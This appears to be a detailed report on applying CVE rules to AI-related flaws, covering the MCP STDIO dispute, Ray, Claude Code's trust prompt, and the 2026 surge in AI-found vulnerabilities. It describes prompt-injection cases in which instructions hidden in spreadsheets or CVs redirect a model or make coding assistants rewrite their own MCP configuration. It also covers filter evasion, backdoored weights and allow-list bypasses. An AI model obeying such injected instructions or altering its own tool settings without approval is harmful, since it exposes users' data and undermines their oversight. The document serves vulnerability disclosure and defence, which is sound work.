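| A user gets the model to write text that its maker trained it to refuse | No | 4.1.2 |
| A user rewords an instruction so that the prompt filter misses it, but gains no access to data or tools | No | 4.1.6 |
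| The filter skips files over a certain size, although the documentation promises that it checks every file | Yes | 4.1.6, exception |
| An intruder replaces the service's downloadable model with a copy that contains a backdoor | The CNA may decide either way | 4.1.8 |
| An instruction in a spreadsheet makes the model send another customer's data to the attacker | Yes | 4.1.2 |

The jailbreak has no security impact because the user gains no access to anyone's data and doesn't disrupt the service. The supplier can't refuse to assign an identifier just because the report involves AI (4.2.3), but it can refuse for lack of impact. Not every CNA is this strict. INCIBE, for example, assigned an identifier to the flaw that let users of the Millie chatbot evade its restrictions. The result would change if the forbidden text included confidential information, such as a password in the developer's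 instructions.

**The reworded instruction.** The filter missed one hostile prompt, as any filter sometimes will. The case would be harder if the instruction had come from a business partner and made the model report false sales figures to the user. That would harm the integrity of the answer, so rule 4.1.6 would no longer decide the case. David C's example of a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV raises the same difficulty. The CNA would have to judge whether the application was supposed to protect its answers from the people whose documents it reads. It SHOULD consult others about such an unusual judgement (4.4.2), and if it still couldn't decide, it SHOULD assign an identifier (4.4.3).

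The skipped files result from a specific mistake in the filter's code, which the developer can repair without making the filter better at recognising attacks. The documentation strengthens the case for an identifier because customers may have relied on its promise when they decided which files to upload. A supplier with a policy like OpenAI's might still refuse to assign one, on the grounds that the filter is only one layer of defence. If the supplier refused and the flaw were public, a Root would have to decide.

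Under rule 4.1.8, CNAs MAY treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability, so a model replaced with a tampered copy can qualify. This is close to NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights, and an identifier would help users find and delete the altered file. The rule fits less well if a backdoor came from poisoned training data, because nobody altered the finished product. The CNA would then have to rely on the general definition of a vulnerability. A model built as an attack from the start may count as malicious code, which never qualifies (4.1.7).

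When a prompt injection exposes another customer's data, the attacker gains access they didn't have before, which is the rules' first example of a security impact. This is true whether or not the instruction also got past a filter. Nobody can make the model ignore every such instruction, but the supplier can restrict which data the model reads while it is handling an outsider's file. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, the leak of private issues through Duo Chat, is a real case. The record reproduced by GCVE names GitLab as the affected product, not the model behind the assistant. It also includes CISA's assessment that the technical impact was "total", even though an attacker couldn't automate the attack. If another supplier gave its own assistant the same excessive access, that product would need a separate identifier under rule 4.2.14, because both suppliers had a more secure way to use a model.

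## What happens when the supplier says the behaviour is intended?

Suppliers sometimes answer a vulnerability report by saying that the behaviour is intended. This can be a good answer, as with Langflow, which lets logged-in users run Python on its server by design. The answer is harder to judge when the supplier makes a component for other developers, because behaviour that is harmless in one product may let a stranger take over the server in another. In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about such a component, the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that starts tools on the local machine.

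### How the STDIO transport starts a program

MCP messages can travel over a network or between two programs on one machine. The local method, STDIO, is named after standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives each program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, the client, such as a coding assistant, launches the tool's server as a subprocess (a program started by another program), then writes messages to the server's input and reads replies from its output. An earlier edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended that clients support STDIO whenever possible.

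The client needs to be told which program to launch. Cantina, a security company, traced this step through the project's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to add MCP to their products. The developer supplies a command, its arguments and any environment variables. The SDK passes them to the operating system, which starts the program with the client's permissions.

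The SDK does not check that a command starts an MCP server before running it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command starts something else, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run. A command that deletes files would therefore delete them before the SDK returned the error.

This doesn't help an attacker as long as the developer or the machine's owner chooses the command. But suppose the spreadsheet service adds a settings page where customers can connect their own tools, with a box for the command. The service runs the command on its own server, so any customer can run programs there. The same box in a desktop program would give customers no new access, because they can already run any program they like on their own laptops.

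### OX Security's findings

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the vulnerable products by how the attacker's command reaches the STDIO code.

| How the command arrives | Products with a CVE identifier | Products without one |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page or setup request accepts any command | GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Langflow and two unnamed products |
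| The attacker uses the options of a permitted program to get past a list of allowed commands | Upsonic, Flowise | None |
| Injected instructions make a coding assistant edit its own MCP configuration | Windsurf | Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, which ask the user to approve the edit |
| The settings page doesn't offer STDIO, but the server accepts it in an altered request | DocsGPT | Letta and one unnamed product |

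The advisory lists 12 identifiers for OX's own findings. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports ten, but its table has only nine different identifiers because Bisheng and Jaaz share one. The advisory gives Jaaz its own identifier and adds identifiers for LangBot and Flowise. It also lists five that other researchers obtained for similar flaws in products including Cursor and LibreChat.

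A developer can easily leave the STDIO route open by accident, as happened with Letta, a platform for building agents. Its settings page offered only network connections, but the server code still accepted STDIO. The researchers changed the connection type to STDIO in a request on its way to the server and ran commands on Letta's production machines.

In Langflow, anyone could get a session token without logging in and use it to add an STDIO server. This flaw is separate from the one in Langflow's code checker. OX found 915 Langflow servers reachable from the internet. It reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it on 18 March.

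OX also reports more than 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count is poor evidence of risk because most of the danger depends on whether an outsider can set the command. The named products and the six live platforms on which OX ran commands are better evidence.

### Anthropic's position

According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for sanitising the input. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

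Model Context Protocol's own *Security Policy* takes a similar view. It says a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the SDK doesn't try to protect the client from it. Anyone who wants isolation has to provide it, because the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". However, the STDIO reports that the policy explicitly excludes are narrower than OX's, because their only harm is that the client or the server can crash, overload or otherwise deny service to the other. The policy does cover injection flaws in the official SDKs.

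The project has also acknowledged that local servers are dangerous. The Model Context Protocol requires clients with one-click setup to show the exact, untruncated command before running it. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from 31 March 2026, which describe STDIO as "arbitrary local binary execution". The two sides therefore agree about what the transport does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse. The consent requirement protects people who install a tool on their own computers, but it would not protect the spreadsheet service, where the attacker would be the person giving consent.

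Anthropic made one change after OX's first report, updating a security document to recommend caution with STDIO adapters, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of the company.

By then, Anthropic was no longer solely responsible for MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists maintainers from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the project's security policy, people report vulnerabilities to the affected code repository, and GitHub's CNA assigns any identifiers. The supplier is arguably the whole project under the CVE rules.

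Several companies that build on MCP gave OX much the same answer. flyingpenguin quotes LangChain as saying that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP, another MCP toolkit, as saying that the specification calls for STDIO to start a subprocess. The post takes this agreement as a sign that the companies haven't thought deeply about threats. It could also mean that they are right, but it is weak evidence of that, because each would have had work to do if OX's view had been accepted.

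### Is there a secure way to use STDIO?

Under rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there was a secure way to use the specification. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Whether the flaw belongs to MCP or to the products built on it therefore depends mainly on whether developers could have used STDIO safely.

Developers could have built their services securely. The spreadsheet service, for example, could offer its customers a menu of three approved tools and keep the commands in its own code. A customer would choose a tool by name and could not alter what the server runs. OX Security itself accepts that a secure way exists, since it recommends letting users choose only from trusted, preconfigured commands. The service could also accept only network connections to tools, as long as its server code rejected STDIO requests.

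Vanna.AI received CVE identifiers for the way it used Python's exec function, but Python itself did not, because many programs use exec safely.

OX's best argument is that the design makes a serious mistake easy and gives developers no warning. Many teams made this mistake independently. Flowise's developers knew about the risk, tried to prevent it and failed. Repairing products one at a time is slow, and some don't get repaired. Upsonic, for example, only added a warning. A change to the SDKs could protect many products at once, and a single identifier would direct attention to their common cause. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives this argument some general support. It advises that MCP's risks require changes from the protocol's design onwards, not just repairs at individual endpoints. But those risks include agents trusting each other's output,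 and the advice is not specifically about the way STDIO starts programs.

OX could also cite rule 4.2.13, under which products that share vulnerable code MUST share one identifier, since it describes the products as inheriting the flaw from Anthropic's SDKs. This argument works only if the SDK code is itself vulnerable, but a product that passes the same code a fixed command is not exploitable in this way. PyTorch's restricted loader was different, because a malicious file could run code even when a developer used the loader as the documentation advised.

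Anthropic has the better case on the rule's wording, because Rule 4.2.14 depends on whether a secure option exists, not on how many developers find it. But this means the suppliers of the vulnerable products can't defend themselves by saying that MCP works as designed. Langflow and Letta should have identifiers too, since OX has publicly named both as vulnerable.

The CVE question is separate from whether the SDKs should change. OX suggested that Anthropic could require developers to list the permitted commands in advance, or to set a flag labelled as unsafe before the SDK would run arbitrary ones. The flag would not stop a developer from making the mistake, but it would be easy to spot in a code review. OX also suggested building a list of allowed commands into the SDKs, but its own findings count against that idea. Flowise and Upsonic had such lists, and both permitted npx, a common tool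 for running JavaScript packages. OX used one of npx's options to run a command that was not on the list.

Some suppliers rejected OX Security's reports about their products. OX sorts their reasons into three groups: the product is supposed to let users run code, the supplier provides only the transport, or the code runs in a sandbox. Under rule 4.1.2, the first and third are good reasons if the attacker gains no access that an ordinary user lacks. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data but notes that attackers could still use it to mine cryptocurrency. That would cost the supplier money, but if the service already gives every user a sandbox in which to run code, the STDIO route doesn't let an attacker do anything more.

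Version 4.1.0 of the rules, in force from 14 May 2025, applied to the dispute. Rule 4.2.14 is worded the same in that version and the current one, so the August 2026 revision would not have changed the outcome.

### Ray's job interface

Ray is an open-source program that spreads heavy Python work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs through an interface on the cluster, and a job can contain any command. The interface did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run commands on the cluster. The security company Bishop Fox reported this in 2023, and MITRE published it that November as CVE-2023-48022.

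Anyscale, the company behind Ray, said the missing login was a long-standing design decision, not a vulnerability. It did fix four other flaws that researchers had reported around the same time. Ray exists to run its users' code, and Anyscale's documentation told operators to keep clusters on a trusted network. Anyscale considered that network, rather than the cluster's own interface, to be the security boundary. The CVE Record is tagged "disputed" and includes a note of Anyscale's position.

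Anyscale's argument is reasonable for a properly isolated cluster. An outsider can't reach the interface, and an insider with permission to submit jobs gains nothing from the missing login. Ray's dashboard, which includes the interface, also listens only on the loopback address by default. However, operators who run Ray on several machines often open the dashboard to the wider network, and some deployment tools do this for them. The argument also depends on everyone on the trusted network being trustworthy, and one stolen laptop inside a company could be enough to take over a cluster.

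Even the loopback address was an unreliable boundary. In 2025 Ray's maintainers accepted CVE-2025-62593 as a separate vulnerability. It let a website use DNS rebinding to reach Ray through a developer's browser. Paperclip's local mode had the same kind of flaw.

Attackers had found exposed clusters before the CVE Record existed. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, which had been active since at least September 2023. The attackers stole passwords and cloud keys and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale responded with a tool to help operators check whether their clusters are exposed. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to attack others. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though this is not a count of victims.

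Ray 2.52.0, released the same month, added a login based on secret tokens. Operators had to turn it on, so installing the new version did not close the interface. The CVE Record was still marked as disputed at that point.

These attacks are strong evidence that documentation alone did not keep users safe. They don't prove that Ray violated its own security policy, since the victims had exposed an interface despite instructions in the documentation to protect it. An identifier was still useful despite the dispute, because only Ray's operators could close off their own networks. Under the current rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs SHOULD assign one when people other than the supplier need to act.

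### What the disputed tag does to scanners and patching

Under rule 4.5.3.11, members of the CVE Program that display a disputed record must show its status and the explanation. No rule covers how vulnerability scanners should handle such a record, so a scanner's maker can report the flaw as usual, give it a lower priority or leave it out.

Leaving out disputed CVE records can be dangerous. Oligo found that some scanning tools did not report the Ray flaw because it was disputed, so companies with exposed clusters received no warning. A security team that filters out disputed records to save time would have the same problem.

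Including the record causes a different problem, because a version number is a poor guide to whether a cluster is at risk. A scanner that flags every version before 2.52.0 will include clusters that no outsider can reach. If it treats later versions as safe, it will miss clusters whose operators never turned on the login. Trying to reach the job interface from outside the trusted network is a more useful test.

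The flaw also does not suit a patch team's routine, because for two years there was no fixed version to install. The practical remedy was to change a firewall rule or move the cluster, which in many companies is another team's job. An alert marked only "disputed, no patch available" is easy to close without doing anything, even though the operator could remove most of the risk the same day.

### Claude Code's trust prompt

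Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works inside a project folder, which can contain settings for it, including the commands that start MCP servers. Someone who downloads a stranger's project therefore also downloads any settings in it. When a user first opens Claude Code in a folder, it asks whether they trust the files there.

This prompt is supposed to let the user decide whether to take the risk. If the user agrees and a command from the project then runs, Anthropic can argue that the user allowed it. Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2025-59536 describes a bug that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the prompt. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, showed that a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, whose commands then started while the prompt was still on the screen.

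Anthropic accepted the vulnerability and fixed it in version 1.0.111. Anthropic had promised that the product would ask before running a project's commands, but it ran them before the user answered, so nobody had to decide whether running such commands is dangerous in general. The security company Expel lists the vulnerability with an EPSS probability of 30.23%.

Check Point also reported a problem with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points in its work. A project could define hooks that ran without separate approval once the user accepted the general trust prompt. Anthropic strengthened the warning, but this problem did not receive a CVE identifier. The outcome was much the same for a user who clicked "yes" without realising that trusting a folder meant running its commands.

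User approval made a similar difference for other coding assistants. OX Security found that injected instructions could lead several of them, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to propose a change to their own MCP configuration. These assistants asked the user to approve the edit, so their suppliers did not consider this a vulnerability. Windsurf made the change without asking for approval, and the flaw received a CVE identifier. OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although its demonstration begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website.

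Cantina describes an earlier Cursor flaw that fits this pattern. Injected instructions could make the agent write a new MCP entry to a configuration file, and Cursor fixed this by requiring approval before the agent writes to such files.

User approval is a fair way to separate intended behaviour from a vulnerability only if users can tell what they are approving. OX notes that users could approve an edit without knowing what it contained. MCP sets a better standard for one-click setup, requiring clients to display the full command. A CNA could reasonably treat a prompt that hides the command as a flaw, because a click would be poor evidence that the user chose to run the command.

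### The three cases under the rule on insecure defaults

Rule 4.1.3 recommends treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Its detailed guidance dates from August 2026, after all three cases, and rule changes MUST NOT apply retroactively to existing identifiers and records (2.1.5). Version 3.0 of the rules was in force when the Ray record appeared. The MCP dispute and the Claude Code flaw came under version 4.1.0, which covered insecure defaults in a single sentence (4.1.4). The table shows how a CNA might decide if the same reports arrived today.

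| Case | What happens if nobody changes a setting | Likely result under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's SDKs | Nothing runs until a developer supplies a command | No insecure default in the SDKs |
| Ray's job interface | Anyone who can reach the interface can run commands | Open to judgement |
| Claude Code before version 1.0.111 | A project's commands could run before the user answered the trust prompt | A vulnerability, because the behaviour is unexpected (4.1.3.2) and the supplier agrees (4.1.1) |

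The result for MCP's SDKs doesn't extend to products that use them. Langflow, for example, gave a session token to anyone who asked and accepted any STDIO command in its settings. That default configuration allows direct exploitation, so a CNA SHOULD treat it as a vulnerability in Langflow (4.1.3.3).

Ray is the hardest of the three cases because parts of the rule support opposite conclusions. Anyone who can reach an interface with no login can exploit it directly, which favours calling it a vulnerability. But a CNA MAY decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known (4.1.3.4). Anyscale's documentation supports the first condition, but the number of exposed servers suggests that the default may not be widely known. The optional login doesn't decide the question, because rule 4.1.3.6 gives weight to a supplier's change of default to address a vulnerability,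 and Ray 2.52.0 left the default unchanged.

The answer may also depend on who or what opened the interface to the network. If an operator did so against the documentation's advice, the CNA SHOULD NOT treat the exposure as a vulnerability in Ray (4.1.3.5). If a deployment tool did so automatically, the insecure default may be the tool's.

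## Does the system keep up with the flaws being found?

A CNA can apply these rules only to flaws that someone reports, and in 2026 AI tools began finding flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Most of those flaws are in ordinary software, such as browsers and code libraries. But many of the same CNAs, databases and patch teams also handle flaws in language model applications, so the extra work leaves them less time for those.

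### How many CVE Records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. "AI supply chain" covers conventional flaws in the software used to build and run AI, "adversarial AI" covers attacks on AI models themselves, and "non-AI" covers everything else. Language models did the sorting, with one agent proposing a category and another criticising the proposal. The system then matched the adversarial records to a NIST list of attacks on machine learning.

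About 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) were in the supply chain category and 0.52% (670) were in the adversarial category. Two thirds of the AI records therefore describe conventional flaws, such as the missing login check in Langflow. Adversarial records became more common from 2024, but some of the attack types that NIST lists still had little coverage.

AI records are so rare that small sorting errors could change these figures a lot. If the system wrongly labelled one in 200 ordinary records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases and nearly double that category. It could also miss AI flaws whose descriptions don't mention AI. Maugeri recommends using fuller advisories and more capable models. The study doesn't cover flaws that never received a record. There may be many of these, since few of the companies that Piao and colleagues examined mention AI issues in their disclosure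 policies.

Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a Trend Micro report that found more than 2,100 AI-related CVE Records in 2025, or 4.42% of the year's total, up from about 1,600 the year before. Those two years add up to far more than Maugeri's total for the whole period, so Trend Micro and Maugeri must define "AI-related" differently.

Attackers are known to have used only a small share of these flaws. Expel tracks more than 1,250 records for 50 AI suppliers and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. But its definition of evidence includes published demonstration code and EPSS scores, so attackers have probably used fewer. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a narrower measure and reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI systems. VulnCheck also runs canaries,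 which are real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks, and saw attackers use 10 of the 28 flaws on them.

Expel also checked whether three major vulnerability scanners could detect the riskiest flaws in ten AI products. All three covered Langflow's top six. Coverage of Flowise's top three was only 33%, even though one of those flaws had an EPSS probability of about 90%. True coverage may be somewhat better because Qualys, one of the scanner makers, rarely publishes its identifiers.

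### The surge in 2026

CNAs published 48,171 CVE Records in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 FIRST forecast 50,000 for the coming year, and that by April the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that FIRST later raised its forecast to roughly 66,000. All of these forecasts were too low. Data that Mosk compiled from the official list for *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) imply about 73,000 new records between April and October alone. About 31,000 of them appeared after late August, so growth was still accelerating.

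Severe flaws increased too. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, counted records rated high or critical from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The highest monthly count had been about 490 before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Growth across all suppliers was slower. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 severe flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier.

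Better tools are probably not the only cause, as Epoch AI notes that interest in finding flaws may also have grown. Submissions were already rising before the announcement. SecurityWeek (2026) quotes NIST as saying that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. Some severity ratings may also be too high. At the CVE Program's public forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026), Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity. He said models do better when they rate each CVSS property separately than when they produce a score directly.

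GitHub, which assigns CVE identifiers for many open-source projects, had published more than 7,000 of them in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed this was an annual record for any CNA. Ficorilli said that inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year. Later reports were mostly valid, but the flawed ones had become so convincing that fixing a supposed bug could be easier than finding out whether it was real.

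### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) listed these figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
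| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in some cases without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE Records issued | 230 |

The CVE Records amount to about 4.5% of the reported flaws and 0.6% of the possible ones. The number of reports has grown much faster than the number of records. In May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Garrity counted 126 published records in the summer, and only about 100 more had appeared by November.

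Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. After review, a maintainer still has to write a fix, and few had done so. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Some issue a GitHub advisory, with or without a CVE identifier, and others release a fix without announcing it. There were 503 GitHub advisories.

A real bug may not deserve an identifier. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs already reported and bugs outside a project's threat model. *Policy Pulse* reports that curl's maintainers accepted only one of five flaws found by Mythos as a valid vulnerability. Five reports from one project are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a security firm and a maintainer can reach very different totals from the same findings.

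**Large companies.** Mosk compared 13 early members of Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. He measured how each group's monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. He adjusted for each firm's usual level and for changes that affected every firm in a given month. He assumed that without the new model, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

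The estimated effect was 0.784 on a natural logarithmic scale, which means access to the model multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more. Mosk repeated the calculation with a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, which supports the assumption. The estimate was much smaller, about 40%, and less certain when Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison. That comparison had to end in May because some of those firms may have gained access after that, and the effect was still growing then.

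Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew even faster than the total, so the additional flaws were not minor ones. The number of flaws that the firms' own security teams found and published rose from about 4 a month to 32. Suppliers took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative. The firms therefore seem to have avoided the backlog in open-source projects, probably because they have paid security staff and many of them are CNAs for their own products.

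However, Mosk could observe only the flaws that firms disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the flaws found may not have been fixed yet.

Smaller suppliers may also be affected. Mosk estimates that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese suppliers. The fall may partly continue an earlier trend. But if researchers are moving away from companies with the best tools, suppliers with fewer people to handle reports will receive more of them.

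### What the National Vulnerability Database no longer adds

NIST's database was falling behind before most of this happened. Its analysts enriched 42,000 records in 2025, but annual submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

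NIST described its new policy as a risk-based model. The Hacker News (2026) lists the three groups of flaws that its analysts still enrich automatically:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as defined by Executive Order 14028

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST labels other records "Not Scheduled". It also gave this label to records that entered the database before 1 March 2026 and were still waiting for enrichment. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and ITPro quotes it as saying users can request enrichment by email. A security team can do this only if it already knows that a particular record matters.

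Many CNAs supply a score and a CWE entry themselves, so NIST's policy does little harm to those records. The policy is a greater problem for small AI projects with no security staff. If MITRE assigns the identifier as CNA of Last Resort, it often leaves out the score and the CWE entry, and NIST may no longer add them.

Each missing field causes a different problem. Without a structured list of affected products, a scanner may not detect that a company runs the vulnerable software. Without a severity score, a patch team that sorts its work by score may never get to the flaw. A missing CWE entry makes it harder for developers to find similar flaws and adds to the errors that inconsistent labels already cause in statistics.

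CISA's catalogue also omits some AI flaws that attackers are using. Garrity describes attackers using two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to break into VulnCheck's canaries. They collected passwords and keys, installed programs to mine cryptocurrency and tried to reach other machines. CISA had not listed either flaw. Unless Langflow met one of the other two criteria, NIST would not have enriched these records automatically, despite the attacks. The gap extends beyond AI products, since CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw on its canaries in that half-year.

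### AI companies as researcher CNAs

Part of the CVE Program's response has been to let AI companies assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in other suppliers' products. An organisation with this role is a researcher CNA. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out how the companies have to proceed:

1. A person validates the finding, and the company provides evidence that others can reproduce.
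2. The company checks whether the supplier is a CNA, or whether the programme's list of partners names it under another CNA. In either case, the company must not assign an identifier.
3. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company works with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
4. The company tells the supplier that it can get an identifier through any CNA it likes.
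5. If the supplier is not a CNA and no other CNA has assigned an identifier within 72 hours, the company can assign one and publish the record.

The 72-hour wait seems to govern who assigns the identifier, not how long a maintainer has to fix the flaw. The same document requires companies to notify suppliers before public disclosure and to avoid exposing users unnecessarily. But its statement that a company "can assign and publish" after 72 hours could be clearer, because someone could read it as permission to publish before a volunteer has written a patch.

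Records from the pilot must include a CWE entry and useful version information, and the company should propose a fix where feasible. These details could supply some of what NIST no longer adds. The CWE entries will need careful checking, though. At the July forum, Obinna Okeke presented research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact weakness.

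### When exposure seems unrealistic

The pilot also tells companies to "not assign" an identifier when an installation could expose a flaw to untrusted input but is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in practice. This is meant to keep out flaws that a model can demonstrate but nobody is likely to encounter, such as the curl bug that required a website name beginning with a dot.

This instruction appears to conflict with rule 4.4.3, which favours assigning an identifier when a CNA can't decide. The two are compatible if the company is sure that no realistic installation is exposed, because the rule covers only unclear cases. The pilot's terms also state that they supplement the general rules and don't replace them. A company that remains unsure after a good-faith effort should therefore assign an identifier.

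The word "unsupported" causes more trouble. Anyscale told operators to keep Ray clusters on a trusted network, so a cluster open to the internet was arguably an unsupported installation. Read literally, the pilot's terms would stop a participating AI company that found Ray's missing login from assigning an identifier, even though attackers had been exploiting the flaw on exposed clusters. Another CNA could still assign one, since the terms bind only the pilot's participants. A model that judged relevance from the documentation would also wrongly exclude the flaw. The instruction would work better if it excluded flaws in unsupported installations only when those installations were also uncommon.

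### Who has joined

Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status under the pilot. The CVE Program planned to evaluate the pilot after six months and then decide whether to continue, change or end it. As of early December 2026, the program does not appear to have published any results.

Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This is separate from Anthropic's role in the pilot. The article appears to be AI-written, so it is weak evidence for the exact date and wording. It also presents the designation as a way to assign CVE identifiers to Glasswing's findings, but most of those are in other people's software, which the scope it describes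 wouldn't cover.

The ordinary status normally gives Anthropic the right of first refusal over flaws in its own products, such as Claude Code, but the researcher role gives it no such priority over flaws in other suppliers' products.

### Whether more records mean more risk

Speakers at the July forum disagreed about how worrying the surge is. Gamblin, in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", argued that the CVE Program exists to name flaws and that the list is growing partly because more organisations are finding and reporting them. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Ray Carney of Tenable added that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but a company can't determine from it whether to fix that vulnerability first.

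People who handle vulnerability reports described a system under strain. Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of Last Resort face growing queues and often have to decide with incomplete information, while overloaded suppliers struggle to confirm the reports they receive. Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of Perl's software archive, said that long AI-written reports can make real flaws harder to assess. In a survey during the forum, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports, and many mentioned backlogs and burnout. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to attend.

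Most of the available evidence supports Gamblin and Hansen on attacks:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new CVE Records (Garrity) | 2.7% in the second half of 2023 | 1.4% in the first half |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (Garrity) | 194 in the 2025 comparison period | About 200 in the first half |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
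| Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months (Mosk) | About 6.5 a month before the launch | About the same after it |

Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. The shorter median time is less reassuring because it gives defenders less time to install a fix. These figures are also early, since attackers may take months or years to use a published flaw, and Mosk's numbers are too small to show a moderate change in either direction.

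A lower share of exploited flaws doesn't show that the new tools prevented attacks. Mosk points out that a flaw found by searching code is less likely to be already in use by attackers than one found by investigating an attack. Adding many flaws found by searching code therefore lowers the percentage even if the number of attacks stays the same. Finding flaws before attackers do should eventually reduce the number of attacks, but the data don't show this yet.

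The work has grown even though the number of attacks has not, because someone has to examine each report to know whether it matters. Another reason for caution, according to Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, is that flaws can become more serious when an attacker combines them, as with the two in vLLM.

The speakers also differed on what companies should do. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA has argued that security leaders need to be able to say that some flaws will never get a patch. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can take longer to debate whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. Capital One uses AI to write fixes, and people review all of them, but about 80% need no changes. This works well for a company that controls its own code and releases it often. Customers who depend on a volunteer's project still have to wait for the volunteer or repair the code themselves.
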